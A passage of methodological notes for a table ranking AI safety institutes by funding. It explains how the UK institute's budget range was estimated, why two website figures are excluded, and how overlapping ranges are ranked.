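The range takes some judgement. The lower end assumes that a tenth of the money goes unspent, about the same share as in the NIST category that includes AI in fiscal 2025. The upper end adds a quarter of the new £120 million, in case the government spreads it over four years starting this year. It doesn't allow for the institute receiving the whole sum this year, because little of the year remained when HM Treasury announced it.

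Two figures on the institute's website could mislead someone filling in the row. The £66 million is out of date. The site also lists priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing, but that is the value of whole supercomputing programmes that the institute shares with other users. It is 25 times the institute's annual budget and does not belong in either the amount or the in-kind column.

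Institutes whose ranges in the table overlap should share a rank, even if their middle estimates differ. The UK institute's lowest value is $72 million and the highest among the other four is $15 million, so the UK institute ranks first and the others tie for second.
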